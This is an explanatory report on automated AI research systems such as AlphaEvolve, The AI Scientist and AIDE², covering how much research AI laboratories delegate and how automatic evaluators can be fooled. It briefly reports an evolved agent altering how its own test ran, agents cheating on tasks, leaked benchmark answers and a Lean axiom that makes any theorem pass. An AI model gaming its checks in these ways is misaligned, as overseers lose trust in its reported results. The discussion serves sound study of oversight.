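# Delegating technology design and evaluation to automated AI research systems

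## What is handed over when AI designs and tests technology

An automated research system is one or more AI agents that propose designs for a piece of technology, test them, and use the results to propose better ones. An agent is an AI model that takes actions, such as writing and running code, over many steps towards a goal. Engineers use these systems to design algorithms, computer chips, laboratory experiments and methods for training new AI models. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work. An engineer had an idea, built it, measured it, and decided whether it was good enough to use. AI can now do much of the building and measuring, and come up with some of the ideas. Companies that make AI have delegated the most, and they use these systems to help develop their next models.

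People disagree about how much of the decision-making should be handed to AI along with the work. A company can let an AI system search for better designs overnight, then either have a person examine the best one or skip that review.

### Four steps and a sorting routine

These systems run through a cycle called the design loop, which has four steps: generate, test, choose and adopt. A sorting routine can serve as an example. It puts a list in order, such as names alphabetically or payments by date. Software sorts so often that even a slightly faster routine saves a great deal of computing time.

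In the generating step, the system proposes designs, called candidates. Suppose it writes two hundred versions of the routine. One drops a comparison that the old version made twice, another reads the list from memory in a different order, and many don't work.

An evaluator tests each candidate design by scoring it automatically. For a sorting algorithm, the evaluator might be a small program that runs each version on ten thousand lists, checks that every list comes out in order, and times the run. For other technologies, it can be a circuit simulator, a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing systems), or a second AI model acting as judge.

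In each round, the system builds on the fastest versions from the previous round that sorted correctly. Choosing them is mechanical only once somebody has decided what "fastest" means. A version can be quick on short lists and slow on long ones, and whether that counts as better depends on which lists people sort.

Adopting means putting the winning candidate into use. The new routine replaces the old one in a shared library, and thousands of programs then rely on it, most of them written by people who will never hear about the change. A bad candidate that would waste only a second of computing in the generating step can corrupt a company's payroll once it is in the library. Google DeepMind's AlphaDev system followed roughly this process in 2023, when it found faster routines for sorting very short lists and the maintainers of a widely used C++ library adopted them.

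Inside an AI company, the candidate may be a training recipe instead of a sorting routine. Testing it can tie up expensive chips for days. Adopting it means training the next model that way, and that model may then run the loop itself. AI already does a good deal of the generating and testing there. At a workshop on the subject held in July 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone. The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), adds that AI judges now filter training data and grade solutions on a very large scale.

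### Ability and authority

An AI system has the ability to do a step if it can do it well enough, and the authority if it may do it without anyone's approval. People often treat the two as the same, which causes a lot of confusion.

In the sorting example, a system that can write, test and rank two hundred versions can also submit the winner to the library, since submitting is one more command. The library's owners decide whether the system has permission to run that command, and they can withhold it from an excellent system or grant it to a mediocre one. A busy maintainer who clicks "approve" without reading has in effect granted it. Human review here means that a person examines the design and has the power to reject it before anyone uses it.

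Benchmarks measure an AI system's ability, but whether a company should give up its veto also depends on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and which step the system would take over. Letting a system generate designs freely in a closed test environment is a small concession compared with letting it decide which ones to adopt. A group of Chinese and Western scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 proposed a limit on AI systems' authority, asking that no system improve itself without explicit human approval.

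Toner and colleagues distinguish two jobs that drive most of the research in an AI laboratory. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret unexpected results, rank ideas, allocate computing power and design benchmarks. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with engineering, especially coding. But the scientists' tasks carry most of the authority, because allocating computing power determines which candidates are tested and designing benchmarks determines what counts as success.

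### How much the laboratories delegate

"AI does our research" can describe anything from a spelling check to a system that nobody watches. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress, proposed a scale for these differences in June 2026. Its researchers were unhappy with forecasts of the automation of AI research that extrapolate from computing power or the length of task AI can complete, because neither directly measures how much of a researcher's job AI can do. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore breaks the job into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. O\*NET is a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in them. Its entry for computer research scientists opens with a very broad task, analysing problems to develop solutions that involve hardware and software. A typical Epoch task is much narrower, such as watching a training run and catching problems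 as they emerge.

| Level | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing of value | Everything |
| 1, marginal | Looks things up now and then, polishes a write-up | Work as they did before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Make the decisions and join the pieces |
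| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a broad request | Supervise, correct the course, approve the outputs |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

At level 2, a programmer rewrites a sorting routine with some suggestions from AI. At level 3, the programmer asks the AI for one piece at a time, reads it, and decides what comes next. At level 4, the whole instruction might be "make this sort faster", and some hours later the AI returns a finished routine with measurements, which the programmer accepts or rejects. At level 5, the routine goes into the library without the programmer's approval, and possibly without their knowledge.

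A widely repeated statistic depends on the exact wording of level 4. At this level, AI "leads", which means it is "completing most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Human approval therefore ends only at level 5. But people see less of the work before then, going from reviewing everything at level 2 to perhaps seeing little more than the result at level 4.

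Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has applied the scale to itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, sets out three things for the public to follow: how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and where the computing power goes. Soni (2026) reported the August figures for Reuters in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from 1% in March. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, so roughly two thirds was at "collaborates" itself and less than a tenth was below it. None of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous.

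The 26% is the share of work in which people only supervise, steer and approve, not the share of decisions that Anthropic has given away. How much protection this offers depends on how closely people look before they approve, and they had a lot to look at, since about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Anthropic also screens every action before an agent carries it out. Soni reported that in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 21,000. But blocking forbidden actions is different from reviewing designs, so a poor training recipe that breaks no rule would presumably pass.

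Writing code is also very different from leading a project. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that Anthropic put Claude's share of the company's merged code (code added to its shared software) at 80% in May. Three months later, Claude led about a quarter of the research. The two figures measure different things and should not be subtracted from each other, but writing most of the code is still several levels of responsibility below running the laboratory.

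The figures should be treated with caution because Anthropic graded its own work, on a scale that Epoch AI itself calls "quite subjective". Two honest graders might disagree about where "collaborates" ends and "leads" begins. A rise from 1% to 26% in five months is probably too large to be explained by generous grading alone, but it doesn't support precise conclusions. Anthropic says it plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor these numbers.

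METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has examined the related question of how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to a summary by the organisation Globaia, METR found that AI mainly helps human researchers and cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". That fits the empty top level in Anthropic's figures. Anthropic had the right to black out confidential material, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company did so for most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, that METR has close ties to the industry, and that a stock market listing was days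 away when his article appeared. None of this makes the findings false, but the redactions prevent outsiders from reconstructing them.

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has drawn up a second scale, the five-step "Steps of AI Adoption". Epoch's levels apply to individual tasks, so one laboratory can be at level 4 for fixing bugs and level 2 for choosing experiments, while Cherny's steps describe how far people have adopted AI in their way of working. Rentier Digital's *What Is Your AI Maturity Level?*, a blog post that turns the steps into a three-question test, scores a person and their AI as a team. The post also makes a criticism that applies equally to Epoch's scale. Talk about levels tends to overlook that AI can build almost any piece of software, including the opposite of what the person needed. A high level shows how much someone has delegated, but not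 whether delegating it was wise.

### From Good's ultraintelligent machine to today's agents

If every task in AI research reached level 5, AI systems would be building their successors without people. The idea dates from 1965, when I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones again. Good concluded that this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument is about ability. He touched on authority only when he added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

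For decades, no one had a machine on which to try any of this. A modest version arrived in 2016 with neural architecture search. A neural network is the kind of program that modern AI runs on, and its architecture is the arrangement of its parts. Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google had one network propose architectures for other networks. Their computers trained each proposed network, measured its accuracy, and used the score to adjust the network that proposed it. The loop generated, tested and chose architectures without human involvement, but people decided everything else: which parts it could use, how to measure success, and whether to use the result.

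Systems built on language models that write code can now propose anything a programmer could write down, instead of choosing from a fixed set of options. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does this with algorithms, and The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, tries to produce whole research papers. Toner and colleagues note that OpenAI aims to build a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

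Writers use two terms loosely for this work. "AI R&D automation" is the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces new AI. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that speeds up such work, including coding assistants, and they include the design of better hardware. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 uses the term for the growing delegation of research work to AI. "Recursive self-improvement" is the extreme case, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which do the same in turn. AISI applies this term once the process needs no human intervention. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a system that could design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, but adds that "We are not there yet".

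The word "self" deserves some suspicion, and Salvaggio asks what it refers to. When Claude works on the next Claude, it is working on a separate model rather than rewriting itself. It uses a company's chips and data, and so far that company's staff oversee the work, though their role is in dispute.

### What people still decide

AISI reports that AI agents at the leading laboratories write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. AI therefore does much of the generating and testing in the loop, while people still make the important choices, such as whether sorting is worth speeding up and whether to pursue the winning candidate.

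The first argument for delegating further is speed. A system that can test thousands of designs overnight will sit idle during the day if a person has to review each promising one. Programmers also stopped reading machine code long ago, when they came to rely on compilers to translate their programs, and software has kept working. Some observers described by Toner and colleagues see AI in research as a similarly mundane step, like adopting a modern programming language or replacing paper with a spreadsheet.

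The reply is that translation tools played no part in deciding what to build. Toner and colleagues worry that people would understand and control less of the research as AI did more of it, and that faster progress would leave everyone, including governments, less time to notice problems and intervene. They expect competition to push companies to automate even where they dislike these effects. AISI adds that the larger the share of the work AI does, the more each generation of AI shapes the next.

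Much here depends on how far automation will go, and experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about that. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress to highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The two groups started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so Toner and colleagues think new data may not resolve the disagreement. Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

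## How an automated system generates and improves designs

Automated research systems usually need many attempts to produce a good design. Most of the changes they try fail, but they build on the few that help. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, a program can look nothing like the original.

### The AlphaEvolve loop

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a good example of how such a system works, and several later tools follow the same pattern. A person defines what counts as a good solution, and the system works out how to reach one (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

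The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator. The starting program has to run, but it can be crude, even a one-line function that always returns the same number. Comments in the code mark the blocks that AlphaEvolve may rewrite, and everything outside them stays as it is. The evaluator is usually a Python function that returns one or more numbers, where higher means better. The user can also add background material, such as equations or research papers. The loop then runs as follows:

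```
store = [starting program and its scores]
repeat until the computing budget runs out:
    parent, examples = pick programs from store
    prompt  = parent + examples + their scores + instructions
    edit    = language model's reply to prompt
    child   = parent with the edit applied
    scores  = evaluator(child)
    add child and its scores to store
return the best program in store
```

The store holds past programs with their scores and outputs. At the start of each round, the system draws from it one program to improve (the parent) and several others as examples.

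Next, AlphaEvolve assembles a prompt. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the task is to improve a program that trains an image classifier. The prompt contains an earlier version that classified 79.6% of images correctly, the current version at 86.2%, and a request for a new idea. This gives the model a record of what people or earlier rounds have tried and how well it worked. AlphaEvolve also varies the wording of its prompts at random, and it can have a model write better instructions, which it stores and evolves separately.

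The model replies with an edit that gives an exact passage to find and the text to replace it with. This lets it change a few lines of a long file without rewriting the rest. In the classifier example, the model added layers to the network and replaced the method that adjusts its weights. Novikov and colleagues used two models together. Gemini 2.0 Flash is fast and produces many ideas, while the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally produces a better one.

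The evaluator then runs the new program. A thorough test can take around 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can start with small, easy tests and give harder ones only to programs that do well. The scores influence which programs the system draws from the store again. They also appear in later prompts, where the model can compare them.

A search that always worked from its current best program would soon get stuck. There might be no small edit that improves that program, while a slower one contains an idea that would eventually lead to a better design. AlphaEvolve uses two methods from older research on evolutionary computing to avoid this. One, called MAP-Elites, sorts programs by their characteristics and keeps the best of each type, so a short, simple program can be kept even if a long, elaborate one scores higher. The other divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately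 for a while, so that variants of one early success don't replace everything else. Scoring programs on several measures also helps, even when the user cares about only one, perhaps because programs that do well on different measures tend to work differently.

FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system, used a similar loop but evolved a single function of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of replies from a small language model. AlphaEvolve can evolve whole files with hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of replies. It also performs better with a better language model, whereas FunSearch did not benefit from a larger one.

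### From 49 multiplications to 48

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying matrices (grids of numbers), which computers do constantly in graphics and AI. The school method for two 4×4 matrices takes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 multiplications of single numbers. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

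Strassen's method saves multiplications by adding entries together before multiplying them. Every method of this kind is a list of R products:

```
product r = (weighted sum of entries of A) × (weighted sum of entries of B)
each entry of the answer = weighted sum of the R products
```

The hard part is finding weights that give exactly the right answer for every pair of matrices while keeping R small. Mathematicians describe this as breaking a three-dimensional array of numbers, a tensor, into R simple pieces. For 4×4 matrices and R = 48, 2,304 weights have to satisfy 4,096 equations at once.

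AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights, rather than asking a language model to guess them. The starting program was a standard numerical method that begins with random weights, measures how wrong they are, and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error. The evaluator ran each candidate program from several random starting points and recorded the smallest R the program reached, along with the share of starting points that reached it. Because R seldom changes, the search relies on the share to detect gradual improvement. A program that reaches 49 from half its starting points is better than one that reaches it from a tenth.

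Over 15 successive changes, the models reworked much of the program. They replaced its method of adjusting the weights, started it from smaller values, and added random noise that faded as the search went on. They also added a penalty for weights far from a whole or half number. This penalty helped because the evaluator rounded each weight to the nearest whole or half number before checking the method, so a method that was only approximately right would fail. The program eventually found an exact method with 48 multiplications, using complex numbers (numbers that include the square root of −1).

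Nobody had beaten 49 multiplications in this setting for 56 years, but the setting is narrow. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, though they could not be nested to multiply larger matrices. Another AI system had reached 47 for arithmetic that uses only the numbers 0 and 1. The new method can be nested, and nesting it six times multiplies two 4,096×4,096 matrices with 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, a saving of about 12%. Multiplying complex numbers takes more computation than multiplying real numbers, so the saving applies most directly to matrices that already contain complex numbers.

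AlphaEvolve improved the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 different sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 matrix from 66 to 63, but the 3×3 case stayed at 23. For some sizes, the researchers got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. Novikov and colleagues used only problems that a computer can score and left out any that need a person to run an experiment.

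### Ten problems in computer systems

In engineering problems, unlike matrix multiplication, which design is better depends on the workload. In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried the same approach on ten problems from research on networks, databases and cloud computing. They used three freely available tools, GEPA, ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, the last of which reimplements AlphaEvolve's core. They ran each tool with two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 100 rounds at a time, and repeated every run three times.

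On eight of the ten problems, the best combination of tool and model scored higher on average than the human design. This comparison favours the tools because it picks the best of six combinations afterwards, and an engineer wouldn't know in advance which to use. The tools fell short on the other two problems. For copying data between clouds cheaply, their best average cost was about 10% above the human design's. For organising teams of AI agents, their best average score was 0.333, compared with 0.380 for the human design, although Cheng and colleagues elsewhere list a 7% improvement for the same problem.

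One success shows why it is useful to keep ideas that don't work at first. Some large AI models consist of many parts called experts, spread over a set of chips, and software has to move the experts so that no chip is overloaded. An open-source method from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek took 693 milliseconds to do this, and a private version from an unnamed leading laboratory took 19.5 milliseconds. ShinkaEvolve's method took 1.51 milliseconds and balanced the load equally well. It sorts the experts by workload and assigns them to the chips in a zigzag, first left to right and then right to left. When the zigzag first appeared, it brought no gain and sometimes made the balance worse. The large improvement came later, when the program applied the pattern at several stages of the calculation.

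Cheng and colleagues also asked OpenEvolve to order database transactions so that they conflict as little as possible. It started from random ordering and arrived at the best published method, but this may not count as a discovery, because the researchers suspect that the language model's training data included the paper. They then changed the problem to one with no published solution, in which the software receives the whole batch of transactions in advance. OpenEvolve's schedules for this version took 60% less time than the published method's, which is much better evidence that the loop can find something new.

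Each search took eight hours or less and cost no more than $30. These figures exclude writing the instructions and building the evaluator, which took people from a few hours to a few days. In a survey of more than 30 systems researchers, designing and evaluating solutions took about 40% of research time. The tools take over this work, while people still choose the problem, build the evaluator and write up the result.

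People also steered these automated searches. The data-copying search stalled after eight rounds. The researchers then suggested sending data along a shared route instead of a separate one for each destination, and the search's score rose by 48%. But more help doesn't always improve the result. On a scheduling problem, starting from a simple program led to a better result than starting from the best published one, which kept the search close to what people had already done. Hints about batching also led the transaction search towards worse designs.

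### What more hours buy

A company that runs these systems has to decide when to stop them. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the research group ByteDance Seed, offers the most systematic evidence on how scores grow with time. It has 134 tasks in areas such as scientific problems, software, formal mathematics and games. The human effort recorded for each task averages 57 hours. Five AI models each attempted every task three times, for 12 hours each time. They could test their work freely and submit it to a separate judge, which scored it on hidden cases and returned feedback.

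Progress on a single task was irregular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all 134 tasks, however, the best score so far followed a smooth curve:

```
S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)
```

Here t is the number of hours worked, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time needed to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the curve rises. If t_mid is 4 hours and β is 1, the average reaches 50% of the ceiling after 4 hours, 75% after 12 and 90% after 36. Tripling the time from 4 hours to 12 adds 25 percentage points, and tripling it again adds only 15.

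The curve fitted closely in runs of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks. When fitted to only the first six and a half hours of a 12-hour run, it predicted the rest to within about one point on a 100-point scale. Three other S-shaped curves fitted almost as well, so the evidence supports the S shape more strongly than the exact formula. The curve also describes averages, so an engineer can't use it to predict whether a particular stalled search is about to make a breakthrough.

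ByteDance's researchers also found that one long run did better than several separate attempts, which suggests that agents use what they learn along the way. They compared leading models released since September 2025 and estimate that the speed of this learning doubles about every three months. The study dates from July 2026, so the estimate is based on less than a year of models, or roughly three doublings.

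### Choosing the question as well

In all the work described so far, a person chose the problem. The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI, also chooses what to study within a broad field. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the system as a pipeline with four phases.

The system first builds up a collection of research ideas, each with a title, a reason for pursuing it and a plan for the experiment. It searches the scientific literature and drops any idea that is too close to existing work.

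The system then runs experiments in one of two modes. In the first, it modifies a working program that people provide. In the second, it writes the code from scratch and explores many versions in a branching search. The search has four stages: getting a basic version working, tuning it, running the main experiments, and removing parts of the method to see which ones matter. The best version from each stage becomes the starting point for the next.

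In the third phase, the system writes the paper. It fills in a conference template section by section, using its notes and charts, and searches for work to cite over 20 rounds. An AI reviewer then grades the paper.

AlphaEvolve uses a numerical score to measure whether a program has improved. No such score exists for whether an idea is worth a paper, so Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers written by their AI system to human reviewers at a workshop of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. The organisers consented, and the reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers came from an AI system, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance. It reported a negative result, which suited the workshop's focus on ideas that had failed. The organisers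 said it would very probably have been accepted, but the researchers withdrew it because they had agreed beforehand to withdraw anything the system wrote. The other two papers did not meet the threshold. Sakana AI published the research in *Nature* on 26 March 2026.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, against 32% at the main conference. The system's one success in three was below the workshop's rate, even though people had picked the most promising outputs at each stage. Nobody edited the papers. Yamada and colleagues also reviewed all three and judged that none was good enough for the main conference. They list undeveloped ideas, faulty code and invented citations among the system's common failures. The experiment shows that an AI system using early 2025 models could carry a modest piece of research from idea to finished paper. It provides little evidence of how often such a system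 produces work that anyone would want to build on.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, called the harness. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (2026) defines the harness as the agent's prompts, tools, rules for managing context, and control flow. A design loop can improve the harness like any other program, without the expense of training a new model.

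The idea goes back to the Gödel machine, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are almost never practical. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaced proof with testing. Sakana AI developed this system with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. A coding agent edits its own code, and the system tests the new version on a programming benchmark. The system keeps earlier agents in an archive, and any of them can become the parent of a new one, for much the same reason that AlphaEvolve uses islands.

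*Darwin Godel Machine* reports that the agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20.0% to 50.0% after 80 rounds. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 53.0%. The language models inside the agent stayed frozen, according to the summary *Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents*, so the gain came from the harness.

The method assumes that agents better at fixing bugs will also be better at improving themselves. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a successor presented at ICLR in 2026, found that benchmark scores are a poor guide to an agent's ability to improve itself. Its system instead judges an agent by how well its descendants perform, and it beat earlier systems of this type in less time.

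AIDE², from the company Weco AI, applies the approach to AI research itself. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or designing a search algorithm. It sees a public score and has a fixed budget in dollars, so it can't do better simply by spending more. When the money runs out, the agent submits one solution, which the system scores on data the agent never saw. The agent's grade is the average of these hidden scores. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents and proposes a rewrite, which replaces the current agent only if its grade is higher.

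The system ran unattended for eight days, produced 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 scored by a research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Two more runs kept two and four rewrites.

Three of the changes show what a useful improvement looks like:

- The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far. The final agent chooses among five strategies, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite", favouring those that have paid off while still trying the others. Every five steps it also tries a different strategy on its best solution.
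- The starting agent put its full history into every prompt. The final one uses a short summary, which made prompts up to about 50 times smaller and left more money for further attempts.
- When at least 15% of its programs crash, the final agent adds the most common error messages to its prompts.

About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a hidden grade had beaten the current agent on the public score, so a system that relied on the public score instead would have accepted them. The rejected rewrites included separate island populations, which AlphaEvolve uses to maintain variety, so the best way to do this seems to depend on the task and the budget.

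Grades vary from run to run, and some rewrites lost by margins too small to mean anything. Some of the seven winners may therefore have been lucky. Better evidence comes from four benchmarks that played no part in the selection:

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Weco's human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
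| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly improved on the stripped-down agent it started from. Its lead over the human-designed agent is less impressive than it looks, because the two practically tie on FML-Bench and the human-designed agent did no better than the starting agent on ALE-Bench. The weather result is striking because none of the selection tasks involved weather, but it comes from one task and three runs. The final agent also cheated less on a separate set of tasks, although nobody had selected for that.

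A better harness can make up for a weaker model. With a budget of $20 per run, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 on ALE-Bench in the final harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 in the starting harness. On MLE-Bench, Fable 5 gained almost nothing from the new harness.

Srikanth and colleagues call this recursive self-improvement, but Weco's human-designed agent proposed every rewrite during the eight-day run, using a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7. The improved agents proposed none. In a separate experiment, which the researchers call an ignition test, they put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop and compared it with the human-designed one, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 for the evolved agent and 0.782 for the human-designed one. The evolved agent reached that level in about half as many steps, but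 three runs are too few to establish that it is faster. AIDE² can improve an agent at research, but there is no evidence yet that the improved agent is better at making further improvements, which an intelligence explosion would require.

### What the systems could not change

| System | Described by | Could change | Could not change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Novikov and colleagues | Marked blocks of a program, some of its prompt instructions | The evaluator, the rest of the program, its language models |
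| The AI Scientist | Yamada and colleagues | Its ideas, experiments and papers | The research field, its own four phases, which papers went to the workshop |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | *Darwin Godel Machine* | The coding agent's own code | Its language models, how it chose parents and maintained the archive |
| AIDE² | Srikanth and colleagues | The research agent's search strategy, memory and prompts | Its language models, tasks and budgets, the rule for accepting a rewrite |

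*Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine and lets the agent edit the mechanism that generates new agents, so the system can change how it improves itself as well as how it does its tasks. Other projects deliberately leave high-level decisions to people. In the month-long virtual cell project, an automated system proposed and tested programs, while one researcher and the system's developers decided how to rewrite its harness.

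Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a Chinese review of self-improving systems since 1981, found that people or outside software had always controlled the goals, the checks and the authority to grade.

These limits exist for different reasons. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers left changes to its archive rules for future work, so a later version could well remove that limit. Weco deliberately hid the grading data to stop agents from optimising the grade directly. Even so, an agent was able to change how its own test ran. The scoring script for one task had a bug that crashed the whole evaluation if a single test case failed, and the final agent's code includes a sensible patch that prevents the crash.

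## How automatic tests stand in for human judgement and how they are fooled

Every design loop keeps the candidates that its evaluator scores highest. A scoring program measures only what somebody wrote it to measure, so it can miss that a design solves the wrong problem, which an engineer reading the design may notice. In their work on computer systems, Cheng and colleagues found that AI-generated solutions are "only as strong as their evaluators". A company that wants to stop reviewing designs by hand needs to know how reliable a passing score is, and that varies greatly between kinds of evaluator.

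### From proof checkers to AI judges

The table lists five common kinds of evaluator, starting with the most trustworthy. The order is approximate, since a careful simulator can be better than a sloppy test suite.

| Evaluator | What a pass establishes | How a bad candidate can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms | The formal statement differs from what people meant |
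| Exact test suite | The output is right in every case tested | It fails in a case that nobody included |
| Simulator | The design works well in a model of the real system | The model leaves out something important |
| Benchmark | The average result on a sample of tasks is good | The sample is unrepresentative, or the answers are within reach |
| AI judge | Another AI model approves | The judge has blind spots of its own |

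A proof checker is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. It is most useful for proofs that are too long for people to check with confidence, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups in the mathematics of symmetry. Scientific American put the human proof at some 15,000 pages, or perhaps nearer 10,000, in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. If a proof like this is written in a formal language, nobody has to read all of it or trust its author, whether a person or an AI agent.

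People still have to read the statement of the theorem. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) states the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, a widely used formal language. The theorem takes only a few lines, which state that every finite simple group belongs to one of several families or is one of 26 exceptions, but each family and each exception needs a definition. An error that made the theorem false would probably be noticed, because no valid proof would exist. An error that made one of the families too broad is more dangerous, because the theorem would be easier to prove and the checker would accept the proof.

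The axioms need reading too. Van Doorn wanted only to state the theorem, so he added an axiom that let him leave out proofs:

```
axiom omitted {P : Prop} : P
```

This axiom declares that any proposition P is true. A contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* openly called a similar axiom a "cheat", and it did no harm in a project without proofs. But if a checker accepted this axiom in a finished proof, it would accept any theorem. A human reviewer therefore has to examine the statement, the definitions and the axioms, which is still far less work than reading 15,000 pages.

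Few engineering designs come with a proof that they work. AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying matrices does, because a computer can exactly check the 4,096 equations that show it is correct for every pair of matrices. By contrast, a sorting routine that has passed tests on ten thousand lists might still fail on an empty list or one that contains the same name twice.

For larger systems, even running the tests is hard. Cheng and colleagues explain that researchers mostly use simulators because a real system's code is often too long for a language model to read at once, and because a simulator can be orders of magnitude faster. But they say it is difficult to build a simulator that needs little computation and still faithfully reproduces something as complex as a database. Their own problems were easier to test because it's simple to check that a load balancer has assigned every task, and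 the code was short enough for the researchers to understand each solution. Even so, their tools differed in strictness, as ShinkaEvolve builds only on programs that give correct results, while OpenEvolve doesn't require this.

Another weakness of benchmarks is that their answers may be available somewhere. NIST, the US standards agency, describes how this happens on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents must fix real bugs in public software. Later versions of the software already contain the fixes, so an agent that can access a later version can copy them.

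### The AI Scientist's reviewer

One AI judge is the model that grades The AI Scientist's papers. It writes five separate reviews of each paper, following the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It then acts as the conference official who reads the reviews and decides whether to accept the paper.

Yamada and colleagues tested the automated reviewer on papers written by people, comparing its decisions with those of the ICLR conference. One set contained 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, and the model's training data might have included some of them and the decisions on them. The other set contained papers from 2025, after the training data ended. The human figures come from a 2021 NeurIPS experiment that measured how often reviewers agreed with one another.

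| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Accepts a paper the conference rejected | Rejects a paper the conference accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (2021 experiment) | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| AI, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| AI, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two success rates, one for papers that deserve acceptance and one for papers that don't. On the 2025 papers, the AI reviewer got 83% of the first group right and 48% of the second, for an average of about 66%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

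Yamada and colleagues conclude that their AI reviewer performs about as well as human reviewers. Its balanced accuracy is similar, but it makes the opposite mistakes. Human reviewers reject about half of the good papers and accept one in six of the bad ones, while the AI reviewer accepts about half of the bad ones.

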